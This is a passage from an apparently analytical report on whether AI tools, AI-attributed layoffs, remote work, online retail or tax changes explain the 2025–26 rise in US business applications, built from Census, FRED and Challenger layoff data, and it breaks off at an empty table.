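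### Remote work, earlier trends and industry codes

Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation to AI in these comparisons, because jobs that people do on a computer are easier to do both from home and with AI. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, the correlation between AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do from home is 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. If remote work made it easier to start a business, industries more exposed to AI would have grown faster even without AI.

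Gallacher tested AI exposure and remote work together. With only 19 sectors, the method couldn't separate their effects. With 82 narrower industries, remote work still strongly predicted growth, but the AI effect disappeared and its estimate turned slightly negative. He argues that remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, so controlling for it removes part of what he wants to measure. But people could work from home well before ChatGPT, and that may have had its own lasting effect on who starts a business. His results are about equally compatible with AI or remote work having raised applications.

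Earlier trends are a smaller problem. Gallacher found no sign that exposed sectors were already growing faster in the two years before ChatGPT. Among narrower industries, however, exposed ones grew faster around 2020, when the pandemic sent office workers home. Bena and colleagues found no earlier gap, and their estimates grew when they left out 2020. Adjusting for industries' recovery from heavy pandemic closures made no difference to their results, but this doesn't account for a lasting change in where people work.

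Industry codes could distort both papers' results, because the Census Bureau's software assigns them from applicants' own descriptions. Suppose a freelance administrator who would have written "office support" in 2021 now writes "AI workflow consulting". The software might classify her under professional services, which is more exposed, instead of administrative services, even though her work is much the same. Such changes would make applications seem to rise in an exposed sector and fall in a less exposed one.

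The Bureau has also had less time to correct the codes for 2026 than those for 2022, so they are less settled. Neither paper includes an estimate of the size of this error. Only a large error could explain the whole rise in professional services, but a smaller one could affect a difference of only 3.8%.

### Layoffs in the same industries

An exposure score measures how much of an industry's work AI can do. If AI lets a founder manage without a copywriter, it may let an employer manage without one too. Industries with high scores should therefore have both the largest savings for founders and the most workers at risk of losing their jobs. Under both the layoff and cost explanations, filings should grow fastest in those industries.

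The extra 24,000 monthly applications in professional services could come from consultants in secure jobs who found that AI made a side business affordable, from consultants who had just lost their jobs, or from both, and the industry totals would be the same in each case.

In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found job losses and new firms in the same places. They followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. After ChatGPT's release, startups whose work was fully exposed to AI cut employment by 8%. The number of new startups rose 6% in industry-state combinations that were more exposed to AI. The extra jobs at new firms roughly offset the losses at existing ones.

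It is doubtful that the workers who lost their jobs founded many of the new firms, even though the pattern looks that way. The cuts fell mainly on junior staff. About half of those who left took around six months longer to find work, and many accepted lower pay. The founders Bena and colleagues studied had worked for 15 years on average. The samples differ, but they suggest that the people losing jobs at startups were not typical founders.

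Esposito and Zhang found less overlap across the whole economy. Using payroll data for 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026, they found no clear difference in job losses between industries more and less exposed to AI. If AI had already pushed large numbers of people out of exposed industries, a difference should have appeared. They found no difference in jobs at new workplaces either, so the extra applications in exposed industries had not yet led to noticeably more hiring there. These null results could mean that AI's effects were still too small to detect or were absent. The data also stop before most of the layoffs announced in 2026.

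*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used all Chinese firm registrations up to the end of 2024 to compare small areas that had more and less AI expertise before ChatGPT's release. Firm creation jumped in the areas with more expertise. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, which was equal to 6.0% of new firms nationally. Chen (2026), discussing the paper at a webinar, noted that the new firms had smaller founding teams and more first-time founders. US layoffs can't explain the increase, but local job losses in China could if they were concentrated in the same areas.

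### Where the founders came from

Following individual founders separates the two explanations better. Bena and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to find the previous employers of roughly 15,000 startup founders. They reasoned that if layoffs were pushing people into business, more founders in exposed industries should come from shrinking companies. After 2022, founders in those industries became more likely to come from the fastest-growing tenth of employers, but no more likely to come from the fastest-shrinking tenth.

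The founders' earlier pay hadn't fallen relative to that of founders in less exposed industries, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firms. Bena and colleagues conclude that these people started businesses because of new opportunities rather than weak job prospects.

This is the best evidence for choosing the cost explanation over the layoff explanation, but it has gaps. A growing company can still close a department, so some founders from fast-growing employers may have lost their jobs. The test also can't identify founders who left because they expected a layoff. The sample comes from Crunchbase, a database that investors use to find innovative companies, and founders were matched to LinkedIn profiles for only about a third of its startups. A laid-off marketing manager who registers an LLC and works from home would probably not be in the sample.

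Yan and Zhou (2026), in *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, used a broader sample of about 950,000 people, or 2% of US LinkedIn users. The share calling themselves founders or something similar rose from roughly 7.3% before the pandemic to 7.8% in early 2025. Among people with research or engineering experience in exposed industries, the chance of being a founder rose by 0.18 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Other workers in those industries showed no corresponding rise.

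If AI had made starting a business much easier for everyone, other workers should also have started more businesses. The result suggests that the tools most helped people who already had technical knowledge. It doesn't show why engineers and researchers started businesses, because those best able to use AI may also have been the most worried that it would replace them.

The founder data in both studies also end too early to test the October claim. Bena and colleagues cover startups founded up to 2024, and Yan and Zhou's profiles stop in the first quarter of 2025. In Gallacher's figures, the gap between exposed and less exposed sectors kept widening until March 2026, and AI became the most cited reason for US job cuts only later that year. Founders in secure jobs may have driven the early growth, and laid-off workers may have become more important in 2026.

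## The view that other causes explain most of the rise

Business applications jumped in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. On this view, the jump raised the normal level of applications, and most of the growth since then has come from online selling, rising household bills, and paperwork that doesn't represent new business activity.

### The jump in 2020

The jump surprised economists. The economist John Haltiwanger pointed out in the World Economic Forum's *New business applications in the US hit historic highs last year* (2021) that business startups, especially those likely to hire, had declined in the Great Recession. This time, applications unlikely to lead to hiring rose by 1.3 million compared with March 2018 to May 2019. Ten industries accounted for three quarters of the growth in startups. Non-store retail, which is mostly online shops, accounted for a third,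 and the others included trucking, food services and personal services.

Decker and Haltiwanger (2023), in *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic*, connect the surge to changes in how people worked, shopped and lived. Applications shifted from city centres towards the suburbs, where office staff now worked. Applications also rose and fell closely with resignations. People resign more readily when other work is easy to find, so this suggests the surge owed more to opportunity than to layoffs. More employer businesses later opened in the same industries and places, so at least some of the surge led to operating businesses. Even so, Decker and Haltiwanger saw only "early hints" of a lasting revival in business creation.

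In January 2025, Chen Yeh of the Richmond Fed found that the surge had added workplaces and jobs but might be ending, according to *Application Accepted* (O'Trakoun, 2026).

FRED's *Business Applications* (2026), a data series from the St. Louis Fed, gives annual totals of 5.41 million in 2021, 5.08 million in 2022, 5.48 million in 2023 and 5.21 million in 2024. The monthly average over those four years was about 441,000, compared with a little under 300,000 before the pandemic and 468,000 in 2025. The rise to the 2021–24 average therefore accounts for about 84% of the increase between 2019 and 2025, and about 57% of the increase between 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, when applications averaged about 549,000 a month.

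Recent growth also looks faster than it is because it started from a dip. According to FRED, applications averaged 424,447 a month in the first quarter of 2025 and 510,206 in the fourth, a rise of 20%. But the 2023 average was about 457,000, so more than a third of the 2025 rise only returned applications to their 2023 level.

### Side businesses that help pay the bills

People can start a business because their pay no longer covers their costs, even if they haven't lost a job and don't expect to. Pringle reported that in a 2025 survey by the regional bank KeyBank, 35% of more than 1,000 Americans said they were pursuing a side hustle to help pay the bills. Inflation reached 3.8% in April 2026, and the University of Michigan's measure of consumer sentiment fell to a record low of 48.2 in May. Registered Agents Inc counted 624,915 state formation filings in March, the most in any month, and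 Cavanah linked the growth to stretched household budgets.

The survey is weak evidence about filings. It doesn't show whether side hustles had become more common, and many people who have one never register it.

The year 2022 is a better test, because consumer sentiment that June was about as low as in May 2026. Yet 2022 had the fewest applications of any year from 2021 to 2025, which suggests that tight budgets alone are not enough to raise applications. One possible reason is that jobs were plentiful then, so people who needed more money could switch employers or take extra shifts. With hiring slow in 2026, a side business may be one of the few ways left to earn more. A weak job market would then raise filings even among people who keep their jobs.

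Founders' motives also overlap. Sarah Kunst, managing director of the investment firm Cleo Capital, told Marketplace that people were looking for a "safe harbor" from AI, stagnant wages, layoffs and tariffs. Vincent Puopolo, a founder Marketplace interviewed, started a garage-organising business in Maryland with his cousin, laying floors and building shelves. They used web services to register it and build a website, and were operating within about a month. Puopolo then quit his corporate technology job, though he could easily be mistaken for a technology worker who was laid off.

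### Growth in industries far from AI layoffs

O'Trakoun compared applications in February 2026 with the monthly average for 2010 to 2019. The table has nine of the 20 categories, with June figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026).

| Industry | 2010–19 average | February 2026 | Share of total rise to February | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 33,515 | 76,926 | 17% | 97,096 |
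| Professional services | 33,700 | 74,748 | 16% | 82,990 |
| Construction | 24,025 | 47,959 | 9% | 48,933 |
| Other services | 22,482 | 42,499 | 8% | 44,314 |
| Administrative and support | 16,754 | 36,275 | 8% | 36,909 |
| Transportation and warehousing | 14,623 | 33,371 | 7% | 34,512 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 13,282 | 27,903 | 6% | 28,777 |
| Finance and insurance | 12,624 | 19,974 | 3% | 19,512 |
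| Information | 5,297 | 10,974 | 2% | 12,999 |

Retail, construction, transportation, hotels and restaurants, and "other services" (which include repair shops and hairdressers) together accounted for 47% of the rise. Professional services, finance, information and management of companies accounted for 23%. If laid-off office workers who became consultants were behind most of the increase, those four sectors should have a much larger share.

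This comparison covers everything since the 2010s, including the pandemic. The *Small Business Economic Bulletin* from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy (Williams, 2026) examines the more recent rise by comparing applications in 2025 with the average for 2021 to 2024. Retail made up 20.5% of applications in 2025 but 65.3% of the increase.

The next table separates retail from everything else. The December figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, December 2025* (2026), and the November and January figures are calculated from the following month's percentage changes.

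| Period | Retail applications a month | All other applications a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–24 average | 78,063 | about 363,200 |
| 2025 average | 95,855 | about 372,600 |
| November 2025 | about 128,100 | about 408,100 |
| December 2025 | 100,951 | 396,095 |
| January 2026 | about 109,400 | about 417,600 |
| February 2026 | 76,926 | 419,517 |
| June 2026 | 97,096 | 434,327 |

In 2025, applications outside retail averaged only 2.6% more than in the previous four years. The other-causes explanation fits 2025 well, because most of that year's increase came from people or companies that planned to sell goods.

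The pattern changed in the first half of 2026, and by June retail applications were close to their 2025 average while all others were about 17% above theirs. Part of that gap may be artificial, because the Bureau switched to newer industry codes in January. The switch came just as applications resumed after an outage of the IRS's online form, and applications outside retail rose by about 21,000 between December and January. Excluding that entire rise still leaves an increase of about 40,000 a month over the 2025 average.

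Whether retail applications had risen or fallen by June depends on the starting month. From February to June, they rose by about 20,200, from 76,926 to 97,096, which was 58% of the total increase. From January to June, they fell by about 12,300, while professional services applications rose by about 11,600. The retail rise after February was mostly a rebound from that month's slump.

### Internet sellers and the 2026 change of definition

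Retail applications fell by about 27,000 between November and December 2025, and applications from corporations fell by about 18,000, from roughly 80,800 to 62,750. The two declines were probably connected, because the corporation series still included companies set up to sell online.

The U.S. Census Bureau periodically checks which features of an application still predict whether a business will hire employees, and it linked the removal of internet-sales applications in January 2026 to one of these checks. Its notice includes no hiring rate for internet sellers, but presumably too few of them became employers for incorporation to remain a useful sign of future hiring. Applications from corporations were about 44,300 in January under the new definition.

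The corporation series no longer shows a retail boom once internet sellers are left out. In FRED's *Business Applications from Corporations* (2026), which uses the new definition, retail corporations filed about 4,000 applications a month in 2024 and 3,600 in 2025. They filed 3,620 in November 2025 and 3,472 in December, so the series has no spike and hardly any fall.

Agents who register companies in batches for online sellers, some of whom may be abroad, could produce swings like these. Individual small sellers are a less likely cause, because someone who sells candles on Etsy has little reason to form a corporation, and thousands of such people are unlikely to stop filing in the same month. The Bureau doesn't publish the owners' nationalities or the number of companies each owner has, so batch registration is only a possible explanation.

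The new definition affects claims about solo businesses but not the headline count, which still includes internet sellers. Researchers usually estimate solo applications by subtracting high-propensity applications from the total, so internet-selling corporations are now counted as solo. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reported that applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025, while those from companies likely to hire were largely flat. If Nasdaq used the revised series, its one-person firms include online sellers that the Bureau would have counted as likely employers a few months earlier.

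### Companies registered far from their owners

In October 2025, Registered Agents Inc. (2025) counted 20,025 new companies in Wyoming, 77% more than a year earlier, and 6,300 in Montana, 158% more. It added that Wyoming's rules attract owners from abroad and from other states.

Montana's pandemic population boom has since levelled out, according to the company, so population growth can't explain why filings there more than doubled in a year. Registrations from outside the state are a more likely cause, though the state totals don't include owners' addresses.

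These two thinly populated states produced about a third of the national increase in state filings between October 2024 and October 2025. Without them, filings would have grown about 6% instead of 9%. Most of the increase still happened elsewhere, and Florida alone added about 8,100 filings.

State counts can also swing for reasons that probably have little to do with founders. Arizona's count fell 35% between September and October 2025. Missouri's count was 13% lower in October 2025 than a year earlier, yet by September 2026 the state had the fastest annual growth in the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Entity Filings Set September Record as Missouri Growth Leads* (2026).

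This problem affects the federal count less, because not all of these companies need an EIN. The count can still include foreign owners, since the Bureau's exclusions may miss a seller abroad who gives a US business location on the form.

Holding companies and property companies account for a small share of the rise in applications. Management of companies, the category that includes holding companies, grew from about 1,600 applications a month in the 2010s to 6,679 in February 2026, but this was only 2% of the total rise. Real estate contributed 5%. Some holding companies may describe themselves differently on the form, so the 2% could be too low.

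### Changes in tax and filing rules

Axios also reported that part of the increase appeared to come from tax changes that pushed sellers on Etsy and eBay to register as businesses. Online marketplaces and payment services once had to report a seller's receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K only if the seller received at least $20,000 from at least 200 transactions. A 2021 law cut the threshold to $600, but the IRS delayed enforcement and then set it at $5,000 for 2024 and $2,500 for 2025, according to NTU's *Fixing the 1099-K Online Payments Reporting Mess*. Small sellers who expected a tax form for the first time had a new reason to separate their shop's finances from their own.

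The timing of the lower threshold fits the start of the retail rise better than the end. In October 2025 the IRS confirmed that the old threshold would return (TCoL, *Back to $20,000 and 200*, 2025). Retail applications reached about 128,000 the next month. The looser rule is a poor explanation for that spike, although some sellers may not have heard about the change.

Joyce Klein of the Aspen Institute told Marketplace that some applications could also come from existing companies changing their legal structure, which can happen after a major tax law such as the one Congress passed in summer 2025. That law came too late to explain the start of the rise, since applications had already grown by about 29,000 a month between the first and second quarters of 2025, a third of that year's increase. It is also unclear why restructuring would have been so concentrated in retail.

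The IRS's online application system was down from 30 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, and the U.S. Census Bureau warned that this affected its December figures. The outage shifted some applications from the 2025 total to the 2026 total, because people who couldn't apply in the last two days of December applied in January instead. At December's average pace, people would have filed about 32,000 applications in those two days, so the outage could have added at most about one percentage point to the 12.1% growth in the first half of 2026. The effect was probably smaller, since few people register businesses just before New Year.

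### The rise that began in 2025

The main objection to this view is that the level applications reached in 2020 can't explain a rise that began in 2025. Applications had moved up and down for four years without a clear trend, then climbed well above the highest of those years. They were about 92,000 a month above the 2023 average in the third quarter of 2026, and still about 45,000 above it in October, after the autumn decline.

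The conditions behind the pandemic surge had also weakened. Applications rose alongside resignations in 2020 and 2021, but Williams notes that job vacancies, hiring and departures from jobs have all declined in the last few years. If the pandemic pattern had continued, applications should have fallen too.

Michael Normyle, an economist at Nasdaq, argues that AI would be expected to have an effect in early 2025, because people had learned to use the tools and AI systems that could write software with little supervision were arriving. He adds in *The One-Person Business Boom* (Praissman and Normyle, 2026) that AI is "not the only one" of the causes. Measuring from early 2025 also makes his case look stronger, because applications were at a low point then. Applications in June 2026 were 25% above the first quarter of 2025 but 16% above the 2023 average.

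In an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026), Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, gave a comparison that starts a year earlier. Solo-type applications rose 26.8% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026 in industries exposed to AI and were flat in other industries. She agreed with her interviewer, Steven Davis, that remote work had helped create the conditions for the rise and that her data can't show that AI is the main cause.

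The growth outside retail in 2026 is the hardest to explain by other causes. Between January and June, professional services and information together gained about 13,800 applications a month, more than four fifths of the net increase outside retail. Household bills could explain some of that, since consulting in the evenings is a common side business. Online retail can't explain it, and neither can a tax rule that pushed Etsy sellers to register, because the rule gave consultants and programmers no new reason to apply.

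## What the count of AI-attributed layoffs shows

Layoffs blamed on AI could be one reason consultants and programmers filed more business applications in 2026. The usual evidence for those layoffs is the monthly Challenger, Gray & Christmas tally, which depends on both the job cuts companies plan and the reasons they give for them.

### How an announcement becomes a number

The count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, according to CME Group, which runs financial exchanges and publishes notes on economic statistics. The firm also follows company statements and news reports.

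Even a cut that the employer carries out doesn't always mean that someone loses a job. CME Group (2025) points out that employers may be scrapping vacant posts or withdrawing earlier hiring plans. The count also includes buyouts, in which staff accept money to leave. These made up 10,419 of the cuts between January and August 2026.

Employers sometimes announce cuts that will take several years, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas records the figure as announced, according to its *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, mentions this plan alongside the 16,807 cuts that consumer products companies announced that month, the industry's highest total since at least 2012. If the plan is part of that total, some workers counted in November 2026 may keep their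 jobs for another three or four years.

The total doesn't necessarily fall when an employer changes its mind about layoffs. In September 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas found 5,656 cases in which federal agencies had cancelled layoffs or tried to rehire people, and it added them to its count of hiring plans (*Challenger Report September 2025*, 2025).

Announcements and actual job losses can move in opposite directions. Technology companies announced 6,103 cuts in August 2026, their lowest monthly total of the year to that point. Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026) reported that, according to official jobs data, the information sector lost 23,000 jobs that month, nearly three times its average monthly loss over 12 months. The two industry groups don't match exactly, but cuts announced in spring and carried out in late summer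 would produce this pattern.

### One reason for each cut

The firm assigns each cut a single reason. Its August table lists 26 reasons, including a cattle shortage, and their totals add up exactly to the 529,914 cuts announced by then.

Real layoffs are often harder to classify. A software company with falling sales might reorganise around AI tools to save money and cut 1,000 jobs. The cuts could reasonably be listed under AI, market and economic conditions, restructuring or cost-cutting, depending on which reason the company stressed. If they were listed under AI, all 1,000 would count as AI-attributed, even if AI had changed only 300 of the jobs.

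Two cases in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) show how the firm decides whether to attribute job cuts to AI. Visa announced a 7% staff reduction as part of an efficiency push in which AI would reshape work, and the firm counted those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, cut 12 nursing posts after adopting new software. The nurses' union said AI was replacing nurses, which would require the hospital to meet with union leaders under their contract, but hospital leaders called that description misleading. The firm put the 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for cuts that an employer blames mainly on new technology while only hinting at AI.

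The small "possibly AI" category makes a large difference to the growth rate. It contained 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only 12, all at Montefiore, in the first eight months of 2026. AI-attributed cuts between January and November rose 160%, from 54,694 in 2025 to 142,393 in 2026. Adding all the "possibly AI" cuts of 2025 to that year's total reduces the rise to about 90%. Some of the increase may have come from employers naming AI openly when they would previously have been vague.

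### The record for 2026

| Month of 2026 | All announced cuts | AI-attributed cuts | AI share | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% | Not AI in either month |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | AI |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | AI |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | AI |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% | AI |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% | AI |
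| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% | Restructuring |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% | Market and economic conditions |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% | Market and economic conditions |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | Market and economic conditions |
| **January to November** | **692,510** | **142,393** | **21%** | |

September's AI figure is the difference between the running totals for August and September. The October and November figures come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

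Employers announced about 70% of the year's AI-attributed cuts between March and July, and more than a quarter in May alone. Technology companies accounted for most of the early cuts. According to CME Group (2026), they announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons in May, almost as many as employers in all industries attributed to AI that month.

The number of AI-attributed cuts then rose almost 17-fold between October and November. Fortune (2025) described the firm's data as "known to be volatile", and a few large employers can change a monthly total substantially. In July, Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said AI-related cuts had been limited outside technology. By November, consumer goods makers and insurers were citing AI too, including Procter & Gamble and Allstate, which each named it as a factor. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, the most in the firm's records and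 slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

### Whether AI is still the year's top reason

AI was the most cited reason for layoffs in the first nine months of 2026, so articles that repeated this claim in October were correct. The claim was probably no longer true by the time the October figures came out.

Employers blamed market and economic conditions for 105,335 cuts through August and another 25,107 in November, a total of 130,442 without September and October. The full total would exceed the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI if employers blamed market conditions for about 12,000, or 14%, of the 87,275 cuts they announced in those two months.

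Market conditions were the leading reason for cuts in both September and October, so they probably accounted for more than 14% of the cuts in those months. In every other month from March to November, the leading reason accounted for at least a quarter of all cuts. If market conditions accounted for a quarter of the September and October cuts, their total for the year would be about 152,000, roughly 10,000 more than the total for AI.

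The ranking also depends on how the firm labels a few big announcements. At the end of August, AI's lead was 10,840 cuts, fewer than consumer products companies announced in November.

### Fewer announced cuts than in 2025

Announced cuts between January and November were 41% lower in 2026 than in 2025, in large part because 2025 was unusual. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. Private and nonprofit organisations that lost federal funding announced another 20,976. Together these were about 26% of the year's total.

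CME Group put government job cuts in 2025 at 308,167, nearly all of them announced before December. Government cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 totaled 23,794. Excluding government from both years reduces the fall in announced cuts from 41% to about 23%. At the end of August, cuts outside government were down only 15%. The drop grew in the autumn, as employers had announced 153,074 cuts in October 2025, more than three times as many as in October 2026.

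Comparing 2026 with 2023 and 2024 avoids the DOGE problem. Employers announced 686,860 cuts in the first 11 months of 2023, about 722,600 in the same months of 2024, and 692,510 in 2026. By this measure, 2026 was an ordinary year for layoffs. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 197,000 in the last full week of September, close to the lowest level since 1969 (李, 2026, *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*).

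AI became the top reason cited for job cuts partly because cuts for other reasons fell. AI-attributed cuts rose by about 88,000 from the first 11 months of 2025, while all other cuts fell by about 566,000, so AI's share rose from 5% to 21%. If the other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, the 142,393 AI-attributed cuts would have been 11% of the total.

The same number would have ranked no higher than third in 2025. Employers attributed far more cuts that year to DOGE and to closings of stores, units and departments, which accounted for 178,531 by November according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). "Top cited reason" describes how employers explained their cuts in 2026, and a reason can rank first even when far fewer people are laid off.

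### AI as a convenient reason

Layoffs at the financial technology company Block show how hard it is to check an employer's explanation. In February 2026 Block decided to lay off around half its staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools were "enabling a new way of working". Critics called this "AI washing", or crediting AI for cuts a company would have made anyway, and argued that Block was correcting its over-hiring during the pandemic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amrita Ahuja, who runs Block's finances and operations, denied this.

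Ahuja has an interest in defending the company's account, but over-hiring wouldn't prove the critics right either. A company with too many staff may cut deeper, or sooner, because it expects AI to do some of the work. Whether Block can manage with half its staff for several years, and whether companies that hired as fast but used less AI cut as deeply, would be better evidence. The Challenger count can't show whether AI caused the cuts, because it records the employer's explanation.

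Employers have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs and reasons to play it down. Andy Challenger said in July that naming AI can win over investors but put off current and prospective employees. He thought companies had gone from hedging to "aggressively citing it", and expected new regulation to make them more careful again. The count of AI-attributed layoffs could then fall even if companies used AI just as much and in the same ways.

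An employer can also truthfully attribute layoffs to AI without having replaced anyone with it. According to CME Group (2026), Andy Challenger said of the April figures that the money for these roles was going to AI even where AI wasn't doing the work. If a company lays off 500 recruiters to pay for data centres, AI is a real cause of the layoffs, even though no software does the recruiters' work. Such layoffs would be poor evidence that AI can now do the jobs a new founder would otherwise hire people for.

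Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, said that AI "replacing" workers en masse was something "we are not seeing" in the labour data, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The count does not support a claim of mass replacement either. The 112,713 cuts attributed to AI between January and July equal less than 0.1% of roughly 160 million US jobs, so they would be hard to find in national employment figures even if AI had caused every one.

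Academic research doesn't settle the question for 2026. Esposito and Zhang found no clear effect on job losses, but their data ended before the surge in AI-attributed cuts. Gupta and colleagues found losses at young companies, while much of the Challenger count comes from large ones.

AI may also reduce employment in ways the count misses. In October, EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. An employer that hires fewer graduates has no layoff to announce, so the count could leave out much of AI's effect on young people looking for their first job. It could also include many cuts that AI didn't cause.

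### Which arguments need the stated reason to be true

The reason an employer gives for layoffs hardly matters to whether layoffs explain the extra business filings. A former Block engineer who starts a business has lost a job whether Block cut staff because of AI or because it had hired too many people. Layoffs can account for the extra filings only if enough people lost their jobs, or feared losing them, at the right time. The larger share of cuts attributed to AI in 2026 isn't evidence of that, because total cuts fell.

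The claim that AI drives both layoffs and filings requires that AI caused a good part of the cuts employers attribute to it, and that it also helped the people who lost those jobs to start businesses. If half of the 142,393 attributed cuts were really ordinary cost-cutting, AI would have caused only about 71,000 of them, plus any cuts that employers explained in some other way. Some of those 71,000 would be vacant posts or cuts planned for later years, which leave no newly unemployed worker to start a business.

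False or exaggerated claims that AI caused layoffs could still raise business filings, because people who have jobs may file out of fear of losing them.

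## Whether layoffs match the rise in filings in size and timing

If AI-attributed layoffs caused the rise in filings, enough people must have lost their jobs to produce it. Let L be the number of AI-attributed job cuts, r the share of those workers who then file a business application, and D the increase in applications over the year before. These workers account for a share rL/D of the increase.

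IBTimes UK reported 120,136 cuts for January to September 2026, which is the figure used for L. The seasonally adjusted monthly figures from FRED and the Census Bureau add up to about 4.73 million applications in those nine months. FRED's quarterly averages for 2025 give about 4.09 million for the same months, so D, the increase, is about 640,000.

That is growth of 15.6%, close to the 15% in IBTimes UK's summary, so the 15% probably covers the same nine months as the job-cut total. Business Report's figure of 12.1% for first-half growth had made this look unlikely, but first-half growth is about 17% in the seasonally adjusted figures. Revisions may explain part of the difference. If applications grew only 12.1% over the nine months, D would be about 495,000 and the shares below would be about 30% larger.

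### How much of the rise AI-attributed cuts could explain

| Share of workers who file (r) | Filings from 120,136 AI-attributed cuts | Share of the rise in applications |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120,136 | 19% |
| 26% | 31,235 | 5% |
| 10% | 12,014 | 2% |
| 5% | 6,007 | 1% |

Even if all these workers had filed, their filings would account for less than a fifth of the rise. The 26% row uses the share of LegalZoom's unemployed and underemployed respondents who said they were very likely to start a business within a year. Many people with that intention never file, so the true figure is probably lower.

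The table also favors the layoff explanation because D is an increase, while L counts all the AI-attributed cuts of 2026 rather than only the increase over 2025. Employers attributed 54,694 cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2025, equal to 38% of the total for the same months of 2026. Any filings that followed the 2025 cuts are mostly in the 2025 base already.

Fear of layoffs could still explain much more of the rise. The rise equals about five applications for every AI-attributed cut, but if one in 250 people in a workforce of roughly 160 million registered a business as a precaution, that would account for all 640,000 extra applications. Duprey favours a similar explanation. Unemployment was only 4.1% in October 2026, but consumer sentiment had fallen to 48.0 from 53.6 a year earlier. He takes this as a sign that employees are worried about losing their jobs and are using cheap tools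 to set up a second source of income. These figures can't test his explanation, because nobody has counted the workers who registered a business out of fear of layoffs.

### Counting every layoff

Most layoffs never appear in a Challenger report. In the government's Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), employers report how many workers they laid off or dismissed each month for any reason. FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), which reproduces the survey's totals, lists 1.64 million to 1.79 million layoffs and dismissals a month from May to September 2026. The January–September total was about 15.6 million, assuming March's layoff rate of 1.2% meant about 1.9 million layoffs.

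AI-attributed cuts equal less than 1% of that total. FRED listed August's layoffs as 1.641 million in September and 1.768 million by November. That 127,000 revision to a single month exceeds all the AI-attributed cuts of the first nine months.

The 15.6 million layoffs are enough to account for the rise in filings. If 4.1% of those workers filed, their applications would equal the whole increase. But more than 99% of those filers would have lost their jobs in layoffs that no employer had blamed on AI. The larger count therefore makes it more plausible that layoffs lead to business filings, but weakens the case that AI-attributed layoffs are the reason for the rise.

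The rise in filings since 2025 is also hard to attribute to layoffs because employers laid off millions of people that year too. According to FRED, layoffs fell from 5.29 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 5.11 million in the third quarter of 2026. YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges* (2026) put layoffs in February 2026 at 1.721 million, 7.8% fewer than a year earlier.

If the same 10% share of laid-off workers filed a business application in both years, the third quarter of 2026 should have had about 18,000 fewer applications than the third quarter of 2025, because there were about 182,000 fewer layoffs. Applications instead rose by about 185,000. For laid-off workers to have produced that increase, the share who file would have had to rise from 10% to 14%, or, if it started at 5%, to almost 9%.

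The layoff explanation therefore works only if laid-off people have become much more likely to start businesses within a year. Slower hiring could have that effect, but employers announced 107,500 planned hires between January and July, 25% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026). Andy Challenger said the demand was for "work that happens on a floor rather than a screen", so it would do little to help a laid-off copywriter. Technology companies announced nearly nine job cuts for every planned hire.

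Cheaper AI tools could also make laid-off workers more likely to file. The founders would then be laid-off workers, but the tools would cause the year-to-year change in filings, as in the cost explanation.

Layoffs match the rise in filings better in 2025 than in 2026. Annual totals from FRED show 21.2 million layoffs in 2025, about 1.05 million more than in 2024, while business applications rose by about 410,000. If 10% of the extra laid-off workers filed a business application, they would account for about a quarter of that rise. In 2024, however, layoffs rose by 314,000 while applications fell by about 270,000.

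### How many people who lose their jobs start businesses

The best public evidence on r comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey that interviews many of the same people in consecutive months. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) uses it to count adults who didn't own a business one month and were working at least 15 hours a week in their own business the next. Fairlie is an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Kauffman Foundation, which funds research on entrepreneurship, published the report in May.

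Fairlie classes these new founders as necessity founders if they were unemployed and looking for work beforehand. Everyone else is an opportunity founder, including people who left a job, finished a degree or had not been looking for work.

| Year | New founders each month, share of adults | Opportunity share | Necessity share |
|---|---|---|---|
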